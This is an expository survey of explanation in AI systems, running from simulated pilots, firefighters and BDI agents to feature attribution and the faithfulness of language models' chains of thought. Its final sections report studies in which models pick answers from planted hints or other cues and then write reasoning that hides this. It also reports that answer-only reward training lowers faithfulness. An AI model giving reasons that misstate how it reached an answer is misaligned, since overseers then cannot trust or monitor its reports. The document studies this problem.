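Fighter pilots customarily attend a debriefing after each mission to describe the engagement and justify their key decisions. In 1994 W. Lewis Johnson described Debrief, a system that let trainees question a simulated pilot in a similar way. To find an answer, Debrief recalled the situation in which the pilot had made a decision, changed the situation repeatedly and systematically, and replayed the decision to see whether the result was different.

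For example, a pilot on patrol spots an unknown aircraft on the radar, a surveillance plane confirms that it is hostile, and the pilot destroys it with a missile. Debrief could remove the confirmation and replay the decision. If the pilot no longer fires, the confirmation affected the decision.

Debrief can explain a decision by the facts that affected it, without anyone having to record reasons. It can't recover information that made no difference to the decision, so it only partly avoids the lesson of expert systems. Harbers and colleagues object that Debrief works out what a character must have believed, without access to what it did believe. For example, a firefighter might search a basement because his commander told him to or because he thought of it himself. If it was his own idea, the commander may not know where he is and may give an order that puts him in danger.

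If the firefighter had only one of these reasons, replaying the decision without the order would show which one it was. If he had both, removing either one alone would not change his action, so varying one fact at a time would make it seem that neither mattered. If two goals lead to the same action in every situation, replaying decisions cannot show which one the character was pursuing.

### Explainers that depended on the simulation

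In 2004 van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso described an explanation system called XAI, for "explainable AI", in a program that taught officers to command a light infantry company. After a session, a trainee could choose a soldier or unit and ask about its state at a given moment. The answers covered physical matters such as location and health, but not why a soldier had gone somewhere.

Gomboc and colleagues in 2005 and Core and colleagues in 2006 described a successor meant to explain characters' motives and to work with many different simulations. Swartout, who had built XPLAIN, was one of Core's co-authors. The system could report only what a simulation made available, and most simulations did not represent characters' goals, the preconditions of their actions (what must be true before an action can happen), or the actions' effects.

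Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer, in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior*, describe what the developers learned about the "explanation-friendliness" of simulations. At best, a simulation represents goals, preconditions and effects, which the explainer can import automatically. At worst, it contains only procedural rules, and someone has to build a second representation of the behaviour by hand. So even a well-designed modular explainer cannot make up for information that the simulation's designers left out.

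In *Explaining Agent Behavior* (2006), Taylor, Knudsen and Holt accepted that they would have to supply that information separately. They too worked with simulated fighter pilots, but followed Wick and Thompson in keeping the explainer apart from the program it explained. They wrote that Debrief had direct access to the pilot's reasoning, but that its close connection to the pilot program had hindered the pilot's performance. Their own explainer reconstructed what had happened using observations made from outside the pilot program.

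They compared the record of a pilot's behaviour with the kinds of question that users had asked in earlier studies and concluded that the record was clearly not enough. It did not contain the rationale for choosing a goal, for instance. So they gave the explainer five sources of knowledge:

- the record of the pilot's behaviour
- the rationale for the pilot program's design, including which goals serve which others
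- facts about air combat, such as the range of a missile
- what the user's screen was currently showing
- how to construct and present an explanation

Only the record came from running the pilot program. The explainer used its other information to answer questions such as why a pilot was not pursuing some other goal. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged the drawback that the explainer was one step removed from the pilot's actual reasoning.

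### Acting from the top down, explaining from the bottom up

Harbers and colleagues thought that behaviour and explanation should come from the same model. People usually explain each other's actions by beliefs and goals. A program that chooses a character's actions by consulting stored beliefs and goals, known as a BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent, can use the same beliefs and goals to explain them afterwards. Harbers and colleagues thought the model need not resemble human reasoning as long as it produces useful explanations. They took from expert systems the lesson that a system's design must include the concepts its explanations need.

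Their characters' goals form a tree. Here is the tree of a simple firefighter, with the beliefs that activate each branch:

- Handle the incident
  - Extinguish the fire, if there is a fire
    - Use water, if there is water: go to the house, then put water on the fire
    - Use foam, if there is no water
  - Save the victim, if there is a victim: go to the house, then carry the victim away

To act, the program starts at the top. When the firefighter sees smoke and hears the sounds of a fire, the program infers that there is a fire and activates the goal of extinguishing it. Water is available, so he goes to the house and starts putting it on the fire. When he sees a victim, he stops and carries the victim out, because the program ranks saving a victim above saving a building.

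To explain an action, the program starts from the action and works up through the beliefs and goals behind it. Suppose there was no water and a trainee asks why the firefighter used foam. The full answer is that he wants to handle the incident and believes there is a fire, so he wants to extinguish it, and since there is no water he uses foam. Most of this is obvious to the trainee, who knows that firefighters want to handle incidents and can see the fire. The program leaves out what the listener presumably knows, so the firefighter answers only that there is no water available.

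A different filter deals with ambiguity. "Go to the house" appears in two branches, so a trainee may not know which purpose it served. The program moves up from both places until the branches meet, here at the top, and reports the reason for choosing one branch over the other: there is a victim, and saving victims comes before extinguishing fires. Willie Sutton's answer missed this kind of contrast.

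Neither filter handles a change of plan well. If the firefighter went to the house to fight the fire and noticed the victim only when he got there, he will say that he went because of the fire. That is true, but the trainee may take it to mean that he hasn't seen the victim. The accurate answer is that he went to fight the fire, then changed his goal when he saw the victim, and being at the house also served the new goal.

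### Three rules and what their order hides

A tree drawn on paper still has to become a program, and some of what it shows can disappear along the way. Suppose that firefighters normally save victims first, but put out the fire first if there is a danger of explosion, because an explosion could create many more victims. A programmer could write this as three rules, each with a goal, a belief and a plan:

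> Rule A. To handle the incident, if there is explosion danger, extinguish the fire.
>
> Rule B. To handle the incident, if there is a victim, save the victim.
>
> Rule C. To handle the incident, if there is a fire, extinguish the fire.

The interpreter tries the rules from the top and uses the first one whose belief holds. If the firefighter believes that there is a victim and explosion danger, Rule A applies and he fights the fire. Now put the same rules in the order C, B, A. With the same two beliefs, Rule B applies first and he wrongly goes to save the victim. (If he also believes that there is a fire, Rule C applies. He then does the right thing, but the reason he gives is the fire and not the danger of explosion.)

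The programmer expressed the priorities by ordering the rules, as MYCIN's rule authors had done with conditions, and no rule states them. The alternative is to write the choice out:

```
if there is no explosion danger
    if there is a victim, save the victim
    if there is a fire, extinguish the fire
otherwise
    extinguish the fire
    if there is a victim, save the victim
```

This code sets the priorities, but it does not label "handle the incident" as a goal or "there is a victim" as a belief. Both versions can run the firefighter well. The table shows the explanation each could produce when a trainee asks why the firefighter is fighting the fire while someone is trapped.

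| Question | Ordered rules | If-then code |
|---|---|---|
| What is he trying to achieve? | To handle the incident | Not stated |
| What does he believe? | There is explosion danger | A condition holds, but the code does not mark it as a belief |
| Why does the fire come before the victim? | Not stated; it depends on the order of the rules | With explosion danger, the fire comes first |
| Why does explosion danger change the priority? | Not stated | Not stated |

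Either version is enough for the firefighter to act, but explaining its actions requires the information that is explicit in both. Someone therefore has to add to the chosen version what only the other makes explicit, and deleting that addition does not change the firefighter's behaviour. A designer could instead build an interpreter that reads explicit priorities, as NEOMYCIN read its metarules, and the character would then need those priorities to act.

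The last row shows a different problem. An explosion could hurt more people than the one victim inside, but neither program contains this fact. A trainee who wants to learn to set priorities needs it most. MYCIN had the same kind of gap, since it did not contain the reason for not giving tetracycline to children.

### Keeping a record while the plan changes

A character also has to remember what it did and why. The languages for programming BDI agents did not let an agent inspect all of its own reasoning, so programmers who wanted a record had to create it. One way is to have the agent store each step as a new belief. But the agent also acts on its beliefs, so a mistake in the record can change what it does.

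If the firefighter records each action after finishing it, he may put out the fire, see a victim and leave before making the record. When he comes back, he will try to put out a fire that no longer exists, and later steps, such as reporting to headquarters, may fail. Recording each action beforehand is no better, because if something interrupts him between the record and the action, he will believe he has done something he hasn't, and the next step may go wrong.

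In 2APL, the language used to program the firefighter, the remedy is to join the action and its record into one unit that nothing can interrupt. A programmer can instead keep the records in a separate module, where they can't disturb the agent, but may later change how the agent decides and forget to update the module. Swartout had objected to prepared text for the same reason.

Even the choice to code a task as a goal or a plan affects the explanation. A 2APL agent keeps its goals in a list until it achieves or drops them, which makes them easy to cite. But if "extinguish the fire" is a goal, the programmer has to make the firefighter agent drop it before saving a victim, because the agent cannot do both at once. If it is a plan, the remaining steps can wait, but after an interruption it is easy to lose track of which plan an action belonged to.

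### Which part of the tree people wanted

A big tree offers many possible explanations of one action. Harbers and colleagues summarise three studies in which people chose between them. The candidates were the goal directly above the action, the goal two levels up, the belief one or two levels up, and the goal or action that comes next. The researchers expected the best choice to depend on how the action was related to the goal above it:

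- **All:** the goal requires every action below it.
- **Sequence:** it requires them in a fixed order.
- **One:** it requires exactly one of them.
- **If:** it requires the action only when the character has a certain belief.

In the first study, eight instructors from the Royal Netherlands Navy each spent about 20 minutes commanding the response to a fire aboard a virtual ship, then explained 12 of the characters' actions in a way that would help trainees. They wrote 88 explanations, 62 with one element and 26 with two, and the researchers could classify every element as a belief or a goal. The instructors then chose among four prepared explanations for each action.

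In the second study, 20 people who knew nothing about the job read about a house fire and chose explanations for 16 actions of a leading firefighter. The table gives the percentage of choices in both studies.

| Participants and type of action | Goal above | Goal two levels up | Belief above | Belief two levels up | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructors, all | 33 | 50 | 13 | 4 | Not offered |
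| Instructors, sequence | 51 | 21 | 28 | 0 | Not offered |
| Novices, all | 25 | 16 | 50 | Not offered | 9 |
| Novices, sequence | 43 | 14 | 34 | Not offered | 10 |
| Novices, one | 8 | 8 | 85 | Not offered | 0 |
| Novices, if | 2 | 2 | 97 | Not offered | 0 |

The third study used pancake making because it was easy to find people who knew the task. Thirty of them rated the usefulness of explanations from 1 to 5. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, so each explanation received ten ratings.

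| Type of action | Goal above | Belief above | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| One | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Sequence | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The participants also marked which parts of the cook's tree they would use themselves. They picked 1.7 elements on average, and often chose both a belief and a goal.

These results all suggest that explanations should be short, but they differ on what to include. Instructors and cooks tended to prefer goals, while novices tended to prefer beliefs. Harbers and colleagues suggest that novices learn more from a belief because a goal is usually easier to guess, and that experts may not notice that trainees could have guessed the goal. Experts may also care more about the bigger picture. But the navy instructors, as teachers, should have some idea of what helps a trainee.

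The groups disagreed partly because they saw different types of action. Weighted by the number of actions, beliefs made up about 64% of the novices' choices and 25% of the instructors'. But the instructors saw no "one" or "if" actions, for which novices chose beliefs almost every time. If we count only the two types that both groups saw, the novices' figure falls to about 43%, so they too chose goals more often than not. The difference between the cooks and the novices is harder to explain. For "one" actions, the cooks rated the goal above the belief, but the novices chose the belief 85% of the time.

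Harbers and colleagues write that the studies give "no conclusive evidence". They describe the best ratings in the cooking study as not low, because they were above 2.5, which they treat as the average, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5 is 3. Only two of the nine average ratings were above 3, possibly because each explanation contained only one element, when people often wanted two.

All three studies measured people's preferences, but Dhaliwal's experiment had already shown that people's opinions of explanations can differ from how those explanations affect their decisions. Harbers and colleagues planned to compare trainees who received explanations with trainees who did not. In a later study of negotiation training, participants said that a character's explanations had helped them understand its motives. This is encouraging, but it is still based on participants' own impressions.

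### Designing the tree for its explanations

From these results Harbers and colleagues derived five guidelines:

1. Give the character meaningful goals and beliefs, because they will appear in its explanations.
2. Pay attention to the internal structure of the tree, even where it makes no difference to behaviour.
3. By default, explain an action by the belief and the goal directly above it.
4. If an action is one of several that its goal requires, and that goal is itself part of a sequence, mention the next goal too.
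5. If the action is one of several alternatives, cite the goal two levels up in place of the one directly above.

The last guideline prevents answers like "I cycle to the shop because I want to go to the shop." The shopper could also have driven, so the tree needs a goal, "go to the shop", to group the two options. The goal above that, buying ingredients, is a better reason. But only this example supports the guideline. In the studies, novices explaining such actions chose the goal two levels up only 8% of the time, no more often than the goal directly above. The guideline about the next goal is based on three actions in the cooking study, while the default is based on all three studies.

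A simulated job candidate shows how much explanations depend on the tree's structure. The training was meant to teach people to ask about the other side's interests as well as their demands. Someone who wants a high salary may need it for a mortgage, and a lower salary with a yearly bonus might suit both sides. In the first version, the candidate said he proposed a 40-hour week because he wanted to explore each other's wishes on working hours, and accepted a good offer because he wanted to go through the bidding phase. Harbers and colleagues found these answers useless. Without changing his behaviour, they rebuilt the tree so that he wanted to travel around the world in a year's time. He then said he proposed 40 hours because he needed time to prepare for the trip, and accepted a good offer because he wanted to make the trip.

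The researchers invented the trip, but the candidate is fictional too, so he has whatever motives his designers give him. By contrast, when the old Digitalis Advisor gave a wrong reason for lowering a dose, it was wrong about the human body. A fictional candidate's motives can still be bad if they teach the trainee nothing about negotiating or don't fit what he does in the next scenario.

Harbers and colleagues also divide "Why did you do that?" into five questions, which they illustrate with a phone call to a friend.

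| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What were you trying to achieve? | I wanted to wish him a happy birthday |
| Why did you want that? | He appreciates phone calls on his birthday |
| Why does this action achieve it? | Calling someone lets you talk to them |
| Why now? | Today is his birthday |
| Why not something else? | I had no time to visit, and a call is more personal than an email |

A goal tree often contains the answers to the first two questions, in the goals above an action, and to the fourth, in the belief that triggered it. Answering the third requires knowledge of how the world works, which a character does not need as long as the action succeeds. Harbers and colleagues proposed that designers add this knowledge to the model, much as others had added justifications to expert systems.

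### Three levels of explanation for a beer robot

Recent work on BDI agents has relied more on automatic records. In *A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (2025), Yan, Burattini and colleagues extended the interpreter of Jason, a language for programming such agents, to log what an agent does without extra work by the programmer. Their example is a household robot that fetches beer for its owner, orders more when the fridge is empty, and enforces the Department of Health's limit of ten a day.

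They want the robot to explain itself differently to different people. Suppose it refuses to bring an eleventh beer and sends the owner an apology.

| Level and audience | What the explanation contains |
|---|---|
| Implementation, for programmers | The plans the interpreter considered and selected, the intention it created, and the instructions it ran |
| Design, for software designers | The robot sent the message because it intended to deal with its failure to achieve the goal that the owner has a beer |
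| Domain, for users | The robot refused because the request would have exceeded the daily limit |

Formally, each level *i* has three parts:

*L<sub>i</sub>* = ⟨*E<sub>i</sub>*, *b<sub>i</sub>*, *ρ<sub>i</sub>*⟩

*E<sub>i</sub>* is the set of events that can occur at that level. For any event *e*, *ρ<sub>i</sub>*(*e*) is the set of events at the same level that explain it, and *b<sub>i</sub>*(*e*) is the set of events one level down that the explainer used to build it. For example, the explainer adds the event "new intention" at the design level when the implementation level has recorded both "plan selected" and "intention created". Above the lowest level, *b<sub>i</sub>*(*e*) must never be empty, so the explainer cannot report an event that it did not build from events one level down. If one event explains another at the design level, the events used to build them should also be related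 in the same way.

The two lower levels come mostly from the log and the general meaning of BDI terms, but the domain level does not. The robot's program does not identify a dropped goal as "beer request refused due to daily limits", or record that a failed check on the limit explains a refusal. Yan and colleagues propose that developers obtain the events from use cases, which are written descriptions of how a system should respond to its users, and the causal links from experts in the field. They note that the mapping is not unique and depends on its writer's viewpoint. The level that end users would see is therefore the one that depends most on knowledge from outside the program, much like the second model in the Security Assistant.

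The prototype does not yet include the domain level, only the other two, and Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) still leave it to future work in a short paper with the same title. In 2025 they had not tested the tool with users either.

In the worked-out design, the robot refuses by using a plan called "too_much_beer", a name that roughly gives the reason. In the prototype's log, the same kind of plan appears as "p__3". The robot would behave the same way under either name, but a designer reading the explanation would learn much less from "p__3".

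The log is more useful for debugging. Yan and colleagues removed the line that records that there is beer in the fridge after a delivery. The robot then ordered beer again, and the ordinary console output did not make the reason clear. Their tool showed that the robot had chosen the plan for when no beer is available, which points to the missing line. The tool was less helpful when they removed the instruction to open the fridge. It showed that the robot had failed to get the beer, but not that the fridge was shut, because it had no information about what getting a beer requires. The second XAI system had also had trouble with missing preconditions, twenty years earlier.

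### Explaining what happened at a particular moment

In *AgentSpeaX* (2026), Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues argue that an explanation should describe what an agent did on a given occasion rather than what its plans prescribe. This matters when an agent repeats itself. For example, a cleaning robot may check one place and find nothing, then check the next and pick up garbage. The general plan is the same at both places, so the explainer needs a record of what the robot believed at each moment.

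Their explainer gives every reason a time. There are three kinds:

- a desire, D:(*G*, *t*), meaning that the agent was pursuing goal *G* at time *t*
- a belief, B:(*C*, *t*), meaning that it believed condition *C*
- a valuing, V:(*P*<sub>1</sub> < *P*<sub>2</sub>, *t*), meaning that it preferred plan *P*<sub>2</sub> to plan *P*<sub>1</sub> when it could have used either

If the agent passed over a plan because the plan's condition did not hold, the explainer reports that too. If someone asks why the agent took an action at a time when it had not, the explainer gives no reasons, whereas a reconstructive explainer might well find some.

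The third kind of reason has the firefighter's problem. Jason tries plans in the order the programmer wrote them and uses the first that applies. The log can show which plan Jason used, but not whether the programmer put it first because it was better or for no reason. Winikoff and colleagues therefore report a preference only when someone has supplied additional information about preferences. They treat preconditions the same way. They accept that this may make explanations less detailed, and consider it safe because it omits reasons rather than giving false ones.

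Their case study also shows that a faithful record does not necessarily make a good answer. When asked why the robot picked up garbage at time 2, the explainer gives a reply that lists eight factors in the excerpt shown: five desires, the belief that there was garbage, and two entries about the condition that there was no garbage. The navy instructors had mostly used only one. If the user names an alternative, the explainer can shorten its answer by dropping any factor that would have supported the alternative equally well. Winikoff and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which contrastive explanations of this kind improved trust and understanding more than full ones.

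Their explainer has so far run on a record that they translated by hand, although they say Jason can produce the necessary information automatically. All of this relies on the program storing goals and plans as separate items. Winikoff and colleagues warn that plans written by a language model lack a stable structure of this kind, which may make it harder to trace an agent's actions back to a reason.

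## Learned models: explanations without recorded reasons, 2016 to 2026

All these systems had authors who could have written down their reasons, though they seldom did. Clancey could still ask MYCIN's rule authors what a condition was for. Many newer systems learn their behaviour from examples, so there is often nobody to ask about the reasons for it.

Suppose the makers of the houseplant program replace its two rules with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. They collect 20,000 photographs from a nursery, whose staff have labelled each plant as overwatered or healthy. The weights start random. A training procedure repeatedly runs the photographs through the network, compares its answers with the labels, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the errors. The trained network gives any new photograph a score between 0 and 1, and the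 program advises the owner to stop watering if the score is high.

The nursery staff had reasons for their labels, and the engineers had reasons for choosing this kind of network, but neither group chose the weights. Each weight has its value because that value helped reproduce the labels. The knowledge about water, air and nitrogen may never have come up.

### A complete trace that answers few questions

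A developer can print everything such a network does. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another:

*h<sub>l</sub>* = σ(*W<sub>l</sub>h*<sub>*l*−1</sub> + *b<sub>l</sub>*)

Here *h*<sub>0</sub> is the photograph as a list of pixel values, *W<sub>l</sub>* and *b<sub>l</sub>* contain the weights of layer *l*, and σ is a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer produces the score. Printing every *h* in order would record the computation exactly and give a more complete trace than MYCIN's, whose smallest recorded step was the application of a rule.

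A network for classifying photographs may carry out billions of multiplications for one picture. None of the intermediate numbers has a label such as "wet soil", so a person could do almost nothing with a record of them. Davis had doubted that physicians could follow a program that calculated with Bayes' theorem, and a network has the same problem on a much larger scale. Researchers can sometimes work out what a part of a network responds to, but they have to infer it, like someone reconstructing a programmer's reasons from finished code.

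Programmers also have trouble correcting a program when they cannot see why it gave an answer. Clancey (2019) made this point in a talk to a National Academies panel, recalling that MYCIN's team had used its explanation system every day to refine the program's medical models. He called the consumer programs of Apple and Netflix primitive in comparison. Netflix had recommended films to him because he had watched a documentary about the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and he could not see how the films were related to it. The comparison is a little unfair, since Netflix's program does a job that nobody could have done with 450 handwritten rules.

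### What attribution methods add

Feature attribution is the most common way to get something readable out of a trained model. It scores each part of the input, such as a region of a photograph or an item on a form, by how much it contributed to the output. LIME, published in 2016, makes many small changes to the input, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple formula that is accurate for inputs close to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Debrief had found a simulated pilot's reasons in much the same way.

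Another approach uses Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Suppose two networks look for just two signs, yellow leaves and wet soil, and produce these scores:

| Signs present | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Yellow leaves only | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Wet soil only | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The Shapley value of yellow leaves is the average of what the sign adds on its own and what it adds when wet soil is already present:

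φ<sub>yellow</sub> = ½[(*f*(yellow) − *f*(neither)) + (*f*(both) − *f*(wet))]

For Network A this is ½(0.10 + 0.60) = 0.35, and the same calculation for wet soil gives 0.45. The two values add up to 0.80, the difference between the score with both signs and the score with neither. People like the method because it accounts for the whole score.

Network B gives the same two values, 0.35 and 0.45, though it works differently. Network A responds strongly only when both signs are present, like Rule 1, whereas in Network B each sign adds a fixed amount. For a plant with yellow leaves and dry soil, A's score is 0.20 and B's is 0.45. An owner who had seen only the attribution for the first plant could not have predicted this. The word "and" in Rule 1 contains information that the attribution loses. (The method also depends on what counts as an absent sign. It is easy to say for wet soil, but for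 a region of a photograph someone has to decide whether to paint it black, blur it or fill it with background.)

Suppose that the attribution for a real photograph highlights the plastic tray under the pot. This is useful to a developer, because a tray should not matter much, and the fault would have been hard to find in the complete list of calculations. But the attribution cannot show why the network came to rely on trays. Perhaps the nursery staff moved overwatered plants onto drainage trays before photographing them. If so, whoever took the pictures would know that, but no method that only runs the network can discover it.

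Thomson and Schoenherr, in *Knowledge-to-Information Translation Training (KITT)*, similarly complain that many researchers have developed techniques for interpreting algorithms, but fewer have dealt with the need to understand an algorithm as a function of its training data, and few have examined what people require. For a learned model, the training data are the nearest thing to an answer to "Why is this rule right?" In the plant example, the answer would be that photographs with trays were usually of overwatered plants, which correctly explains where the behaviour came from but is also a good reason not to trust it.

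Attribution does little for a learner either. An attribution map is the same for a botanist and a child, whereas GUIDON adapted its teaching to the student. Clancey and Hoffman's *Methods and Standards for Research on Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, with earlier work on tutoring systems. They argue that the tutoring researchers had learned a great deal about explanation and uncovered many of its difficulties, and that this work is directly relevant to newer systems. They suggest that explainable AI could adopt methods from tutoring, since both fields use AI to help people solve difficult problems. Clancey had asked in 2019 whether the explanations from DARPA's new methods were understandable and useful. A test borrowed from teaching would be to give plant owners the highlighted photographs, then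 see whether they could diagnose the next plant without the program.

### Written reasoning as the new trace

Language models seem to fix the oldest complaint about explanation facilities. A language model is a network trained to continue text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a plant's owner asks one why wet soil turns leaves yellow, it can describe the roles of soil air, roots and nitrogen because its training text included botany. It can also define its terms and reword its answer if the owner is confused. MYCIN could not explain its rules in any of these ways.

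MYCIN's explanations had fidelity, but it is now doubtful whether those of learned models do. Developers found that models often do better on hard problems if they write out intermediate steps before answering. This text is called a chain of thought, and developers now routinely train reasoning models to produce a long one. It looks like a trace because it presents steps in order, in English, and ends in the answer.

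A language model's written reasoning is partly a trace. The model reads its own earlier tokens when it produces the next one, so a number it wrote in step 3 can affect step 4, much as a conclusion that MYCIN added to its facts could satisfy a later rule. But the model also does a great deal of calculation for each token, and the text shows only the resulting token. Nothing forces a sentence about the model's reasons to match the calculations behind its answer. MYCIN's engine printed rules it had just applied, whereas a language model produces "I chose this because" the same way it produces any other sentence, by continuing the text plausibly.

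A model may therefore choose an answer for one reason and write down another. For example, if the correct option is A in every worked example in a prompt, a model may pick up the pattern, choose A for the next question, and write plausible arguments for A without mentioning the pattern. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) credits Turpin and colleagues with showing in 2023 that models can rationalise answers that they derived from superficial cues in the prompt. This is reconstructive explanation that nobody designed, and it reads like a record of how the model reached its answer.

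### Ways to test it

Nobody can read the calculations directly, so researchers change something and watch the output. The several ways of doing this each test slightly different things.

One is to plant a hint. The researcher asks a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C, and keeps the cases in which the hint moved the model to C. The hint evidently affected those answers, so a faithful explanation should mention it. If *n<sub>h</sub>* is the number of such cases and *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number in which the written reasoning acknowledges the hint, the score is

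*F* = *n<sub>m</sub>* / *n<sub>h</sub>*

Researchers can also test a model's stated reasoning by tampering with it. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, describes experiments on Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the model gives the same answer despite an inserted mistake, the reasoning was probably not producing that answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* attributes a similar finding to Lanham and colleagues (2023), who found that models could reach the correct answer even when researchers stopped the reasoning early or put errors into it.

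This is close to the deletion test, but the result means something different here. The note on nitrogen did not affect the plant program's advice, which was fine because the note was not presented as a step in the program's reasoning. A sentence in a chain of thought is presented as such a step. If deleting it doesn't change the model's answer, the sentence may still be true about plants, but it is doubtful as a description of how the model reached that answer.

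If deleting a written reasoning step leaves the answer unchanged, the step is only suspect, because the model may hold the same information in its weights. It could still use the fact that wet soil holds little air after that sentence is deleted from the page. Tutek and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with a method that, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), changes the model's weights to make it unlearn an individual reasoning step. If the answer then changes, the model had been relying on that knowledge, whether or not it needed the written step.

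*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks, without hand-made hints, biasing instructions or edits to what the model writes. The model reasons step by step, then answers yes or no. One sign of unfaithfulness is that it gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions, using different reasoning for each. In an invented example, a model might answer yes to both "Does a fern need more water than a cactus?" and "Does a cactus need more water than a fern?", reasoning from leaf area for the first and desert heat for the second. Either argument might seem plausible on its own, but together they suggest that something else, perhaps a bias towards "yes", produced both answers.

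The study found that models trained to think at length were generally more faithful than others, but still not entirely faithful. Without this result, someone could have argued that models give misleading reasons only in artificial situations, such as when researchers plant a hint.

Like Debrief, all of these tests can miss a reason if another would have been enough alone. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* also cites Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), who remark that existing tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works inside. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tries to address this by describing the model's computation in words.

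### What the tests have found

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models usually did not reveal that they had used a hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* gives the rate at which they did as 1% to 20% of cases. A user who read the reasoning to find out what had influenced the answer would usually have missed the hint.

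Other figures are much higher. The same paper reports that Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion weights. Their faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's training method predicted its score better than its size did. *Lie to Me* describes an earlier test that found three reasoning models (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason. But that test used only one set of questions and one kind of hint, which played on a model's tendency to agree with the user.

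The step from 20% to 89.9% does not measure a year of progress, because the models were different, and so probably were the hints and the scoring rules. Scoring alone can change the result a lot. Suppose that a hint changes a model's answer 50 times, and that the reasoning mentions the hint in 30 of those cases and admits that it affected the answer in 15. The model is 60% faithful if any mention counts, but 30% faithful if only an admission counts. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) is about how results depend on the classifier, the program that sorts explanations into faithful and unfaithful. A percentage is therefore most useful for comparing models within one study.

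Findings about where in the text the reasoning matters may be more informative. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports experiments in which researchers corrupted individual steps and measured the change in the gap between the model's score for its chosen answer and its score for the alternatives. The effect disappeared 70% to 85% of the way through, which would be after about step 14 to 17 in a chain of 20. The later steps do not necessarily misrepresent the reasoning, because they may be checks on an answer the model has already reached. The paper also attributes a more troubling finding to Esakkiraja and colleagues (2026), that models decide on answers before they generate the reasoning. In those cases, none of the text could have contributed to the decision.

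Training explains part of this. Developers often train reasoning models with a program that checks the final answer and rewards the model if the answer is right, whether or not the reasoning describes how the model reached it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites work in which this kind of training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held up. The builders of expert systems had learned that they could not put off explanation until the program worked. Developers of learned models should consider it when they choose what to reward, because rewarding only correct answers leaves explanation out.

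Reasoning models usually produce a long draft and a shorter answer for the user, which can also differ. *Lie to Me* reports that Xiong and colleagues found the draft may be more faithful than the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines the same difference in open-weight models. If the draft mentions a hint and the answer omits it, a user who sees only the answer is like a physician who received a diagnosis from MYCIN with one of the rules left out of the explanation.

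A chain of thought also needs more than faithfulness to be useful. *Lie to Me* cites work that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well an observer can follow what matters by reading the text. Developers now publish reports on how monitorable their models' reasoning is.

For some problems, a system can guarantee fidelity by having the model translate the question into symbols, such as equations or a short program, and having an ordinary solver compute the answer from them. The written steps determine the answer because the solver uses nothing else. The model more or less writes a small expert system. *Lie to Me* notes that this method does not extend to open-ended reasoning, where nobody can write the question in symbols. Even where the method works, the guarantee covers only the solver's steps, and the model's choice of equations is as opaque as before.

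### Supplying the reasons by design

Developers can also try to include the missing information from the start, as Swartout did. Three current practices look like attempts at this. Some of the material they add changes the system's behaviour, some only helps to explain it, and the same item can do either at different times.

The first is training on written principles. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models using a document it calls a constitution. Such a document can contain rules alone or rules with their reasons. Suppose a developer wants a medical model not to recommend tetracycline for young children. The document could give only the age limit, or it could add that the drug discolours growing teeth.

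Deleting the document after training does not change the model's behavior, but deleting the reasons before training may produce a different model. The same was true of XPLAIN's causal facts. To find out whether the reasons made a difference, a developer would have to train one model with them and one without, then compare the two on cases where the reason points away from the rule, such as a six-year-old with an infection that only tetracycline can cure, or a new drug that also stains teeth but that no rule mentions. Ordinary cases might not reveal a difference, because the two models could easily give identical advice on them.

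The principles are weaker as explanations than XPLAIN's record, which linked facts to the parts of the program they had led to. Training on a document changes a vast number of weights by tiny amounts and leaves no such record. So when the model says that it withheld tetracycline to protect a child's teeth, the reason may be medically correct and may be what the developer intended, but there is no record that it produced this answer. A developer who wants a clearer connection can put the principle in the prompt, then remove it and ask again to see whether it mattered in that case.

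The second practice is citing sources. In many products, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model cites them in its answer. An easy way to test whether a passage shaped the answer is to remove it and ask again. If the answer changes, the passage shaped it, but if it stays the same, the model may already have had the information and added the citation as support, much as RIETO cited a lathing textbook that the planner had never used.

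Whether the model used the source it cites may not matter much to the reader. A gardener who follows a link to a page on root oxygen can judge the advice on its merits either way, and a source she can check is more useful than a description of the model's reasoning. But someone correcting the system needs to know whether the model used the source. If the advice and the cited page are both wrong, replacing the page will help only if the model was using it. A citation can also mislead when the passage affected the answer but does not support it, and no test of influence will detect that problem.

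The third is recording provenance, which means where the training data came from, who labelled them and what a developer removed. The data shape a system's behaviour more than anything else, but the record of their origin has no effect on it. If the company lost its notes on the nursery, the plant network's score for each photograph would stay the same. With the notes, a developer who saw the highlighted tray could look up how the staff had taken the pictures and explain the highlighting within minutes.

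| Added material | Does it shape behaviour? | What can it explain? |
|---|---|---|
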